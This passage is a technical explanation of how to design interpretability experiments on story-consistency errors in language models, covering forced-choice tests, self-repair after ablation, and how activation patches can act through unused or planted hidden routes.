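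Forced choices require much less text. The researchers could take 200 stories of 6,000 words, each with five characters whose eye colours appear once, and test each story five times, ending it with a sentence about a different character each time. If the model chose wrongly 10 percent of the time, these 1,000 tests would yield 100 errors from 1.2 million words. Even the correct answers would be useful, because D measures how close the model came to a mistake.

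Forced choices are less realistic than free writing because the unfinished sentence gives the model a cue that free writing often lacks. They could therefore miss errors that occur because nothing prompted the model to retrieve the fact. They could also cause errors by requiring a detail the model would have left out.

The model has to produce the contradiction itself, so planting the wrong colour in the text would not help. De Langis and colleagues planted contradictions to test whether models notice them, which is a different ability from avoiding them.

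A compromise is to have the model write the story from an outline that includes a scene with the constable. The model then has to describe Ruth but can choose its own words. The researchers could measure the mechanism precisely with forced choices, then check the result on about 30 natural errors. Finding that many errors would take 2.5 million words, or about 400 stories, and more after excluding false reports and unsuitable errors.

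### Ways the experiment could mislead

Instead of restoring a weak signal, researchers could disable the attention heads thought to retrieve the colour and count the new errors. Other parts of the model may then compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found this when disabling whole attention layers, and Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found it for single heads in several families of models. They compare the change in the right word's score with the change in the head's direct contribution:

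self-repair = change in the score − change in the direct contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 points and disabling it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. The amount of compensation varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the score rose when a head was disabled. Part of the compensation, possibly 30 percent, came from the step that rescales the residual stream before the output. A head could therefore matter for how the model describes Ruth's eyes even if disabling it causes no contradictions. To detect this, researchers can hold the later components and the rescaling at their original values and see whether the effect grows.

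The opposite mistake is to attribute to the model an effect that the patch created. Some methods search for the part of a vector whose replacement changes the answer most. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports that such a patch can combine a direction that does not affect the model's output with one that is normally inactive. The combination changes the answer through a route that the model does not otherwise use.

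In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden routes to four models. These routes never became active on ordinary test sentences. When the routes operated outside the range of normal activity, 81 to 100 percent of one trained patching method's successes on a task with the pronouns "he" and "she" came mainly through them. Measuring how far a patched vector lay from natural ones did not reliably reveal this, because successful patches that used a hidden route were often closer to the natural vectors than those that did not.

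In unaltered GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful patches showed signs of such a route. But in Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 percent for one restricted kind of patch on a grammar task. The problem may therefore be rare in ordinary use, but researchers have to check each new model to rule it out.

Tanyel and Ayvaz suggest checking each partial patch against the effect of copying the whole vector at the same place. On one published benchmark, the trained patches typically had two to three times the effect of the whole vector. The effects of a vector's perpendicular parts roughly add up to the effect of the whole, so if exchanging the markers moved D by 6 points and copying the whole vectors moved it by 4.5, the remaining parts would have to move it back by 1.5. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of the trained patches' excess effect to training that rewards larger effects.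 Averaged differences between markers involve no such training, which is a good reason to use them for the story.

The measured signal may also be information that the model does not use, such as the removal tag at the box number in the boxes task. A weak signal before an error is therefore weak evidence that it caused the error, unless restoring the signal removes the error.

A result could also hold only for the sentence tested. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) notes that the altered text in a patching experiment essentially defines the task. Here, that task would be telling apart two siblings described in one opening line. CodeLlama used largely different early heads for "The whistle is in Box 4" and "Put the whistle into Box 4", so it may also process "Ruth has green eyes" differently from a remark about green-eyed Ruth in dialogue.

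*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends testing a circuit on kinds of prompts that weren't used to find it. For the story, the researchers could estimate the markers from plain descriptions and test them on dialogue, pronouns and facts about clothing. They should also put Ruth sixth among twelve characters, because the positional mechanism is unreliable in the middle of long lists.
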